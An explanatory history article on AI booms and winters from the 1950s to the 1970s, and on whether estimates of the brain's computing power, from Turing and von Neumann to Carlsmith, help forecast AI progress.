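# AI booms and winters, and whether comparing computers with brains predicts progress

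## What an AI winter is, and what it means to compare a computer with a brain

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what otherwise takes human thought. Since the 1950s, the field has more than once attracted money and talent with large promises, then lost both when the results disappointed. An AI boom is a period when funding, hiring and public expectations rise fast. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and belief in it fall sharply and stay low for years. Over the same decades, a smaller group of people estimated how many operations a brain carries out each second and calculated when computers would do as many. This history raises the questions of whether AI moves in cycles, so that a boom is a warning of a winter, and whether knowing when computers will be as fast as a brain helps predict when machines will match people.

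The field of AI took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Official reports in the United States (1966) and Britain (1973) attacked parts of the field, and funding for some leading laboratories shrank in the 1970s, though historians dispute whether that amounted to a winter. They agree that a winter followed the boom of the early 1980s. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it lasted through the 1990s and early 2000s. AI revived in the 2010s, and the far larger boom of the 2020s grew out of that revival. Estimates of the brain's computing power go back to the 1950s, and the best-known forecasts based on such estimates come from books that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published between 1988 and 2005.

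### What falls in a winter

Researchers were already using the phrase "AI winter", a play on "nuclear winter", in 1984. That year, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel at the main American AI conference by describing a worst case, which he thought unlikely. In this scenario, printed in *The Dark Ages of AI* by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), the big government programmes fail, every start-up folds, large companies lose interest, nobody can get a grant for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

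McDermott's scenario combines research funding, private investment and public expectation. Each of these can rise or fall separately, and so can technical progress. Research funding is also uneven. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh noted that membership of the main American computing society's AI group nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, when the elite laboratories had their funding cut.

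Private investment in AI follows commercial hopes. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, put it at around $1 billion a year in 1985 and more than $252 billion in 2024. Inflation accounts for only about a factor of three of that increase. Relying on company money makes a field less vulnerable to a few officials changing their minds and more vulnerable to investors doing so. Public and private funding are still linked, since in Senator's account research grants fell along with commercial spending in the bust of the late 1980s.

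Technical progress can continue when funding stops. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. During those years, statistical methods became the dominant approach to processing language by computer, and in 1996 a manufacturer built a digit-reading neural network from Bell Labs into its commercial cheque readers.

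Expectation is the hardest of the four to measure because people change the labels. After the 1980s, companies kept selling rule-based automation under the name "business logic", and much of the work on neural networks was called "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". Counts of the words "artificial intelligence" in print therefore exaggerate how far the activity fell. They are better evidence about the field's reputation, which is also part of a winter. Senator lists avoidance of the name as one sign of a winter, along with the loss of grants and industry money.

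A boom can also end without a winter. Senator distinguishes three outcomes: disillusionment, where inflated hopes collapse; realism, where enthusiasm fades slowly until people use the technology for what it does well; and "explosion", where the technology meets or exceeds the hopes. Only disillusionment brings a winter, so anyone who claims that AI moves in cycles needs to explain why booms should usually end that way. Haigh's history provides one explanation, which is that early AI had few products to sell and so depended on persuading rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close. That dependence weakens once a field earns its own revenue. There have also been only one agreed winter and one disputed one, so the idea that winters recur regularly is little more than a hypothesis.

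### Hand-written rules and trained networks

From the 1960s through the 1980s, the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit, hand-written rules. The clearest example is the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, wrote their reasoning down as if-then rules and ran the rules on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced it back through the chain of rules and asked the specialists what to change. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes the most celebrated expert system, XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into manufacturing configurations and started with 480 rules. A person can read such a program and see why it gave its answer. But people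 have to spend time writing each rule, and the program can produce nonsense in cases the rules don't cover, and a faster computer fixes neither problem.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training on data sets the strengths of the connections. Each strength, or weight, determines how much one unit's output affects the next. A training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, a machine of the late 1950s, had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Networks with several layers can recognise much more complex patterns, but an error at the output could then come from any weight along many paths. Back-propagation, which a 1986 paper in *Nature* made prominent, works backwards from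 the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Nobody writes down what a trained network has learned, and it is hard to work out from the weights. Training also requires a lot of data and computation. Unlike with hand-written rules, a faster computer can directly produce a better program, so comparisons with the brain's speed matter more for neural networks than they did for expert systems.

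### Counting what a brain does

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives signals mostly through branching fibres called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down another fibre, the axon, to synapses, the junctions where it meets other cells. A spike arriving at a synapse can release chemicals that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. Neuroscientists call the expected size of this change the synaptic weight. Experience changes these weights, which is one way a brain learns. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second.

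The basic counts are all uncertain. The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that the average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion based on those four brains, and from 61 to 73 billion based on a second study of five brains. That error is small when comparing a brain with a computer. The number of synapses matters more. Carlsmith (2020) collected estimates of it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and most lie between 10^14 (a hundred trillion) and 10^15.

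Comparisons between brains and computers go wrong most easily over units. Three are in play:

- Storage is the amount of information a system holds, in bits.
- Speed is the number of operations it performs per second. For AI the usual unit is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation.
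- Total work is the number of operations in a whole job, in plain FLOP. It equals speed multiplied by time.

To estimate how much a synapse can store, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues measured synapses in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and found at least 26 distinguishable strengths (*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, 2015). Since 2^4.7 is about 26, each synapse can hold about 4.7 bits. If human synapses are similar throughout the brain, which is a big assumption, 10^14 of them hold about 60 terabytes. Storage and speed are separate requirements, so a computer can be fast enough but have too little memory. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights his brain simulation needed and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

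Two tasks run at the same speed can differ just as widely in total work. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as many. A chip running at 10^14 FLOP/s would classify the picture in a tenth of a millisecond but take more than a day to train the network.

The commonest way to estimate the brain's speed is a multiplication:

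operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Assuming 10^14 synapses, one signal per synapse per second and one operation per signal, the estimate is 10^14 operations per second. A signal can be counted as one operation because a spike's immediate effect is to add the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage, and an addition is one FLOP. This count leaves out learning, any computing done inside the dendrites, and the process that determines whether the cell fires. Changing the assumptions tenfold changes the result as follows.

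| Assumption changed | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| None | 10^14 |
| 10^15 synapses | 10^15 |
| One signal every ten seconds | 10^13 |
| Ten signals per second | 10^15 |
| Ten operations per signal | 10^15 |
| All three ten times higher | 10^17 |

People have defended values across this whole range. Carlsmith used a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System*, a paper about simulating neurons on purpose-built chips, gives around 3 per second for neurons in the cortex, and several older brain estimates assume 100. The lower numbers look more plausible because spikes use energy, and by one calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 per second would use more than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from living brains may also overrepresent the busiest cells and so overstate the average rate.

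Published versions of this multiplication run from about 10^12 to 10^17, and Carlsmith traced most of the spread to different synapse counts and firing rates. Agreement among them is weak evidence because they share a method, and a flaw in it would make them all wrong. Forecasters could still give dates with numbers this rough because even a large error in the brain estimate moves the date by only years or decades. If the computing speed a given sum buys doubles every two years, a tenfold error is worth 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years, and the gap between 10^13 and 10^17 is worth about 27 years.

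A brain estimate here is the number of operations per second that would be enough to match what a human brain does. In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares making such an estimate to planning a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. Counting that bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but not how few would do. If the existing bridge is steel, the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to it has no clear answer until one says for what purpose. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software.

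### From fast hardware to capable machines

Hardware parity is the point at which a computer's speed equals a given brain estimate. To get from there to a forecast about AI takes an argument with three premises:

1. The work a brain does in performing its tasks can be counted in operations per second.
2. Computers will reach that count, at a price somebody will pay, by a given date.
3. The methods needed to make such computers do what brains do will be available by then.

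If all three hold, machines will match people at about that date. "Match" here refers only to performance, whether or not the machine is conscious. Carlsmith's examples include reading a complex software problem and writing working code for it within an hour, and taking no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*.

The third premise has always been the weak one. Moravec and Kurzweil both saw that hardware needs software and argued separately that the software would come; Moravec thought computing power set the pace. The small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Hardware was plainly not the only obstacle, though the case is not decisive, because copying a particular animal is a stricter requirement than performing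 its tasks by any means. There is also more direct evidence. By 2020 a single chip costing about $10,000 could reach 10^14 FLOP/s, the estimate from the simple multiplication above. No machine that year matched people across the full range of tasks, so either the estimate was too low or the methods were missing.

Neural networks change what the third premise requires. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write directly, so the availability of methods depends partly on hardware, in this case on the total amount of computation. How methods arise also matters for explaining booms and winters. If methods arrive more or less automatically once computing is cheap, progress should follow the hardware, and winters are mostly changes in funding and mood. If methods depend on new ideas, progress can stall until someone has those ideas, and a loss of funding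 may lengthen the delay.

Each period tests a different part of the argument. The optimists of 1950 to 1966 guessed at the first premise and assumed the third. The disappointments between 1966 and 1993 were evidence against the methods of the day, but computers were so slow compared with most estimates of the brain that it is hard to tell whether the methods or the hardware were to blame. The forecasts that Moravec and Kurzweil made between 1976 and 2008 put dates on the second premise. The return of neural networks between 1986 and 2020 is the best test of whether cheap computing leads to the right methods. In 2020 Carlsmith returned to the first premise, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra recast the other two by asking when the computation to train such a system, rather than just run it, would become affordable. The years from 2020 to December 2026 test the conclusion, because by then computers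 had passed many of the brain estimates.

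## 1950 to 1966: the first promises and the first estimates of the brain's capacity

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing forecast machine intelligence and guessed how much storage it would need. He wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with around 10^9 bits of storage would play so well that, after five minutes, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper, thought Turing meant it less as philosophy than as "propaganda" to make scholars take computers seriously as more than calculators.

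### Turing's storage estimate

Turing based his figure of 10^9 bits on estimates of the brain's capacity, which then ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favoured the lower end and believed that most of the storage held visual memories, with only a very small fraction used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would therefore be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 bits, about half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He had no measurement of the fraction used for higher thinking. The Manchester computer he worked with stored about 165,000 bits, some 6,000 times less than 10^9, though he thought a capacity of 10^7 bits was already practicable.

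He worried even less about speed, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells did. He treated this as a margin of safety. But comparing one part with one cell ignores how many cells in a brain work at once.

Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10^9 digits). He wanted a quicker method and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. An experimenter would try one child program, see how well it learned, and then try another. This is closer to how people now train neural networks than to anything symbolic AI researchers did in the next three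 decades.

Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, which was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time. LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, reached 56 per cent. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23 per cent, below the 30 per cent that Turing's forecast requires. When Temtsin (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook GPT-4, an older model, for a person. This gives reason to doubt that GPT-4 could pass for human indefinitely, but Turing's forecast was about five minutes of conversation.

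Turing's storage estimate looks less accurate than his date. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each, or 6,500 times the 10^9 bits he estimated. This isn't a minimum, since a smaller program might also be enough. Still, ordinary computers could store 10^9 bits by 2000, and nobody could program them to play the imitation game well.

### Von Neumann's comparison of neurons and switches

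John von Neumann, the mathematician who first described the basic design of the modern computer, spent his last working months on lectures about computers and brains. The unfinished text, *The Computer & the Brain* (von Neumann, 1958), compared a neuron with the vacuum tube and the transistor, then the switching parts of computers.

| | Neuron | Tube or transistor | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
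| Time to respond and recover | about 0.015 seconds | 10^-7 to 10^-6 seconds | Artificial part, by 10^4 to 10^5 |
| Volume | 10^-7 cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | Neuron, by 10^8 to 10^9 |
| Power | 10^-9 watts | 0.1 watts (transistor) to 10 watts (tube) | Neuron, by roughly 10^8 to 10^9 |

He calculated a neuron's volume by dividing a brain of about one litre by 10^10 neurons, and its power by dividing 10 watts by the same number. Neurons were smaller but slower than artificial parts. Taking both differences into account, he concluded that neurons could perform about 10^4 times as many actions per second as artificial parts of the same total volume or power. This suggested that an efficient brain would do many things at once, while an efficient computer would do a few things very fast. He warned that the two arrangements are not freely interchangeable, because some steps need the results of earlier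 ones and can't run side by side, and a machine that works in sequence needs extra memory to hold intermediate results.

Von Neumann's numbers also imply a speed for the whole brain. If each of 10^10 neurons can respond once every 0.015 seconds, the maximum is about 7 × 10^11 responses per second. He noted that if particular combinations of synapses set off a cell, one ought to count synapses instead of neurons, which he thought would raise the number of working parts by a factor of 10 to 100. That would raise the total to between 7 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13 per second, which is within the range of modern brain estimates. The agreement is partly luck, because neurons fire far less often than their maximum rate but have thousands of synapses each, so the two errors partly offset each other.

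His estimate of memory has held up much less well. He assumed that each nerve cell takes in about 14 distinct impressions per second, like a sense receptor, that each impression is one bit, and that the brain never truly erases anything. A life of 60 years lasts about 2 × 10^9 seconds, so:

14 bits per second × 10^10 cells × 2 × 10^9 seconds = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

Computers then held 10^5 to 10^6 bits. The calculation measures how much traffic could pass through the brain in a lifetime. It assumes that nothing is forgotten, so it treats all of that traffic as storage. It also counts the same information many times, because most neurons get their signals from other neurons. Spread over 10^14 synapses, the total of 2.8 × 10^20 bits would be 2.8 million bits per synapse. Researchers have since inferred about 4.7 bits per synapse in rats. The total is also 280,000 times the top of the range that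 Turing reported eight years earlier.

Despite this wide disagreement, the statistician I. J. Good tried to use the size of the brain to predict when machine intelligence would arrive. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study of early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes Good's 1962 argument that the hard part was building a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. Matching a baby's brain would then require spending many times more, and matching Newton's only a little more than that. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Muehlhauser also found that by 1970 Good had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

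Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, engineers would have no idea how to connect them to simulate a brain. Marvin Minsky, by contrast, said in 1961 that an IBM 704 with more memory could conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704.

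### Dartmouth and the first demonstrations

In August 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month summer study by ten people. Minsky and Shannon also signed the proposal, which gave AI its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected a well-chosen group to make a "significant advance" on at least one big problem, such as the use of language, in one summer. They acknowledged that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But like Turing, they thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

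McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation's Robert Morison offered $7,500 and called it "a modest gamble" on a field that he and his colleagues found hard to grasp. In a letter that Hertog quotes in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, McCarthy hoped to have a model of a thinking machine almost ready to program by the summer of 1956. McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that most people came for short periods that did not all overlap, and that there was "no real joint work".

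The name "artificial intelligence" did more for the field than the Dartmouth meeting did. Shannon had insisted on a modest title for an earlier collection of papers, and many of the contributions had struck McCarthy as pedestrian. This time McCarthy wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". When he and Minsky asked for an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958, they met with enthusiasm. Without the name, McCarthy would have expected a blank stare. According to lecture slides from TU Wien Informatics, they started with two programmers, a secretary, a typewriter and six graduate students. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls AI a brand that let researchers at a few elite institutions tie their work to lofty goals and win support for it.

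Only two groups came to Dartmouth with results from working programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw had the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in formal logic. It searched for a proof in a tree whose branches were sequences of permitted operations. With ten possible operations at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and ten billion of ten, so a computer ten times faster can search only one step further in the same time. To limit the search, the Logic Theorist used heuristics, rules of thumb for abandoning unpromising branches.

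The Logic Theorist worked surprisingly well on theorems from textbooks, and Simon told his students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine". *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) then proposed a theory of how people solve problems. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, was supposed to extend the method to other kinds of problem, but it disappointed. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell spent much of his later career working on the "limitations and inflexibilities" of these early programs.

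Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, by contrast, was a neural network. The US military funded it as an experiment in recognising images, and its camera served as a retina. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh points out that describing the weights as neurons implied a direct parallel with the brain. The parallel was remote in scale, since a human brain has about 200 billion times as many synapses as the Perceptron had weights. Its single layer of weights also restricted the patterns it could recognise, a limit that Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous in a 1969 book.

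### How ARPA paid for the laboratories

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new branch of the US Defense Department, was the main sponsor of AI during the 1960s. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, where McCarthy had moved by 1962. ARPA held no formal competition for this money and did not require the laboratories to deliver anything specific.

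J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT. He gave MIT a great deal of money, returned there to run a project that ARPA funded, and later went back to ARPA for a second term. His hopes for AI were fairly restrained. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), he looked forward to people and computers working as partners. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. That would leave about 15 years to enjoy the partnership, he wrote, although "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

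ARPA's informality was not obviously a mistake, since the same office backed early work on computer networks, graphics and timesharing (letting many people use one computer at once), all of which succeeded. AI funding was also small compared with the military's other spending on computers. But AI researchers needed the largest and most expensive machines available, and few other funders would buy them. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh gives this need and the concentration of the work in a handful of laboratories as two of the reasons a few officials' decisions could harm the field so much.

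### Herbert Simon's predictions

Simon gave dates for his predictions, so they can be checked. He made the four most famous ones in a 1957 talk he wrote with Newell, and gave them ten years to come true. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages from the talk. Simon added more predictions in 1960.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Result |
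|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | Missed by decades |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1957 | 1967 | No clear success; too vague to date |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | 1957 | 1967 | Missed |
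| Machines will duplicate the brain's abilities to solve problems and handle information | 1960 | 1970 | Missed |
| Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Missed |
| Machines will be technically able to replace people in every function in organisations | 1960 | Well before 1985 | Missed |

The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using vastly more powerful hardware than existed when the prediction was made. Chess programs became strong through methods quite unlike human thought, and those methods did not carry over to other work. Many of AI's founders had believed that whoever uncovered the principles of great chess would have uncovered the principles of intelligence in general.

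In 1957, Simon could already point to the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which was composing music in the style of Palestrina. A judge he trusted found the results "aesthetically interesting", but Simon did not say which critics would have to agree, or how many. His prediction about psychology was right about the direction of change. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe how psychologists first resisted and then belatedly accepted his view of thinking as computation, but he had predicted more than that, namely that most psychological theories would be written as programs.

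Muehlhauser traces Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" to 1960, but RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965, which would move the deadline from 1980 to 1985. Muehlhauser also argues that Simon may not have meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face. However, Simon's reason was comparative advantage, meaning that people would keep the jobs where machines' advantage over them was smallest. That expectation concerns who would do which work, so it doesn't change his technical claim that machines would be capable of any work a man can do, which was false in both 1980 and 1985.

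In an email to a philosopher who had asked him about the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four forecasts of 1957 "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. One can defend that judgement only by ignoring the forecasts' ten-year limit. Historians disagree about how typical his optimism was among AI researchers.

### Dreyfus's objections

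The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these claims in 1965 in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute. He saw quick early success on simple cases give way to diminishing returns in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Researchers treated the early success as a first step towards general intelligence, but Dreyfus thought it might not be one, just as the alchemists' real skill with chemicals had not brought them closer to making gold.

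He based this on an account of how people think. Something about a chess position draws a good player's attention to a promising area before he starts calculating, so he does not run through thousands of moves. People use context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means without listing every possible meaning. They see which features of a problem matter before they try to solve it, and they recognise a face or a pattern as a whole without checking a list of its features. A program that follows explicit rules has to replace all of this with search, which becomes unmanageable as the problem gets bigger.

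AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus. Papert answered in 1968 with a memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. In the best-known reply, an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967. He had written that no program could play "even amateur chess", which was true in 1965. The loss was embarrassing, but it did not refute his argument that success at small problems does not generalize. Muehlhauser read the original paper and the replies, and concluded that Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons, and that his critics often misrepresented him.

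Dreyfus's argument was weaker where he assumed that a machine must work as people do to match them. Deep Blue won at chess by searching, the method he thought hopeless. He also tended to write "digital computer" when he meant a computer running hand-written symbolic rules. Neural networks also run on digital computers, and they learn to pick out relevant features without anyone listing them, so his case against the programs of 1965 does not settle what trained networks can do.

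### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first area to lose its funding. American military and intelligence agencies began paying for research in the 1950s because they wanted Russian scientific papers in English. At a public demonstration in 1954, a team from Georgetown University and IBM translated some sixty Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. The team's leader suggested that useful translation might be three to five years away. Nine years later Shannon described the results as "only mediocre". He wrote that a reader could perhaps get the general idea from a machine's translation, but that errors were frequent, and he suspected that first-rate work would require programs with at least a primitive notion of what the text meant.

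The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to examine machine translation. In its 1966 report, the committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in the standard AI textbook that the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Haigh writes only that American funding "dried up".

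Machine translation had much in common with other early AI projects, such as the Logic Theorist and the Perceptron. Researchers had succeeded on a small, carefully chosen problem, promised something far more general, and relied on the military and a few allied agencies for funding in the meantime. But the sponsors of machine translation already employed human translators, so a committee could compare the two, and it found that the machines were worse value. ARPA had no similar way to judge a laboratory working towards general intelligence. It continued to fund MIT and Stanford after 1966, and neither lost its grant when Simon's ten-year deadlines passed the following year.

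## 1966 to 1980: funders withdraw in the United States and Britain

In the ten years after machine translation lost its funding, the American and British governments became less patient with the rest of AI. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a military purpose. In 1973 a report by an eminent mathematician turned British funders against much of the field. By then researchers had also run into a technical problem that bigger computers could do little to solve.

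### The combinatorial explosion

Like the Logic Theorist, most AI programs of the period searched through sequences of steps. With n choices at each of r steps, there are n^r possible sequences, so the number grows exponentially with r. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. The table is based on a computer that checks a million sequences per second, which is generous for 1970.

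| Steps | Sequences with ten choices per step | Time needed | Time on a computer 1,000 times faster | Time on the original computer with three choices per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^5 | 0.1 seconds | 0.0001 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| 10 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years | 3,200 years | 58 minutes |

If each step has ten choices and computer speed doubles every two years, it takes about 66 years before a program can search twenty steps in the time it once took to search ten. Cutting the choices per step from ten to three achieves this without a faster computer. Heuristics cut choices this way, but somebody has to know which ones are safe to ignore.

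In the 1950s and early 1960s, many researchers hoped to avoid that requirement by building theorem provers that worked from logic alone. The mathematician James Lighthill surveyed the field for British funders in 1972 (published with four replies in *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He found that the people most involved in theorem proving now stressed how quickly the explosion cancelled out any gain in computer power. The new theory of computational complexity gave a mathematical reason for this. Researchers who applied it found that many of AI's central problems were "NP-complete" or worse, meaning that no known method avoided explosive growth in the hardest cases (Haigh, Communications of the ACM). Programs could still do well on easier cases, so a good demonstration was weak evidence of how a method would cope with the next problem.

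Speed still mattered. A chess program gains a lot from looking one move further ahead, and programs that processed camera images needed large amounts of computer time just to tell simple objects apart. Moravec argued in 1976 that the machines were too slow. But for general problem solving by search, the combinatorial explosion was a good reason to doubt that better hardware would be enough.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

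In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks with a single layer of trained weights could not do certain simple tasks, no matter how long they were trained.

The standard illustration is the exclusive-or function, XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit has inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights w1 and w2, and a threshold t. It switches on if the sum of the weights on its active inputs is greater than t. To compute XOR, it has to satisfy four conditions:

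- With neither input on, it stays off, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first on, it switches on, so w1 > t.
- With only the second on, it switches on, so w2 > t.
- With both on, it stays off, so w1 + w2 ≤ t.

The second and third conditions together give w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 is greater than t. This contradicts the fourth condition. No suitable weights exist, so no training method can find them.

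The theorems in the book were more general. The perceptrons that Minsky and Papert analysed had a first stage of fixed detectors, each taking input from some of the points in an image, and a single trained unit that weighed the detectors' outputs. A detector that takes both inputs can compute XOR. But to tell whether an image contains an odd number of black points, a perceptron needs at least one detector that takes input from every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that take input from more and more points as the image grows. Perceptrons were attractive because they might recognise a whole pattern by adding up many small local observations, but they can't do these tasks that way.

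These proofs do not extend to networks with more trained layers. Two intermediate units are enough for XOR: one switches on if either input is on, and the other only if both are. The output unit then switches on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky knew that networks could in principle do much more than a single layer. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a reply to Lighthill, cites Minsky's 1954 dissertation for the result that almost any proposed model of a neuron is a universal computing element, meaning that enough of them connected in the right way can compute anything a computer can. Researchers lacked a good method for training the intermediate weights. Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgment", which they did not prove, was that extending perceptrons to several layers would be sterile. They called for research to confirm or reject this judgment, and it turned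 out to be wrong. The leading American laboratories already favoured symbolic AI in 1969, so the book probably reinforced their choice more than it caused it.

### Why Britain commissioned the Lighthill report

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked Lighthill to assess AI, including "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs" (Harper and Powell, 2009, *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill FRS*). Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluid dynamics, but he had no background in AI. He described his report as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. His papers show that he charged £491.40 for 39 full days' work (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*).

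The Council had several reasons to want an outside opinion. It was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh and Sussex, the main British centres, wanted expensive American computers, and Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that the Council was worried about the cost. Edinburgh's researchers had also quarrelled about their aims. Donald Michie, who started the AI group there in 1963, wanted to find principles for designing intelligent robots. Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who joined him from Cambridge, were more interested in using computers to understand the mind. Gregory left in 1970. Howe, who led one of the Edinburgh groups at the time, says in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the Council asked for the review because it had heard about the quarrel.

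Agar's archival research shows that the review was less independent than it looked, because the Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on its direction. Haigh goes further and writes that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. But Agar also argues that Lighthill held throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, and this principle would have made him sceptical of Michie's programme even without the steer.

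### Lighthill's case against a unified field

Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print or working out chemical structures.
- Category B, building robots, covered programs that imitated human abilities without doing useful work, such as playing games or stacking blocks. It was supposed to be a bridge between the other two.
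- Category C covered computer models of the brain and of human psychology.

Agar finds it ironic that Michie had drawn a map of the field very similar to Lighthill's in an earlier report for the Council. Michie's map showed automation and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell, with a question mark on the bar between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

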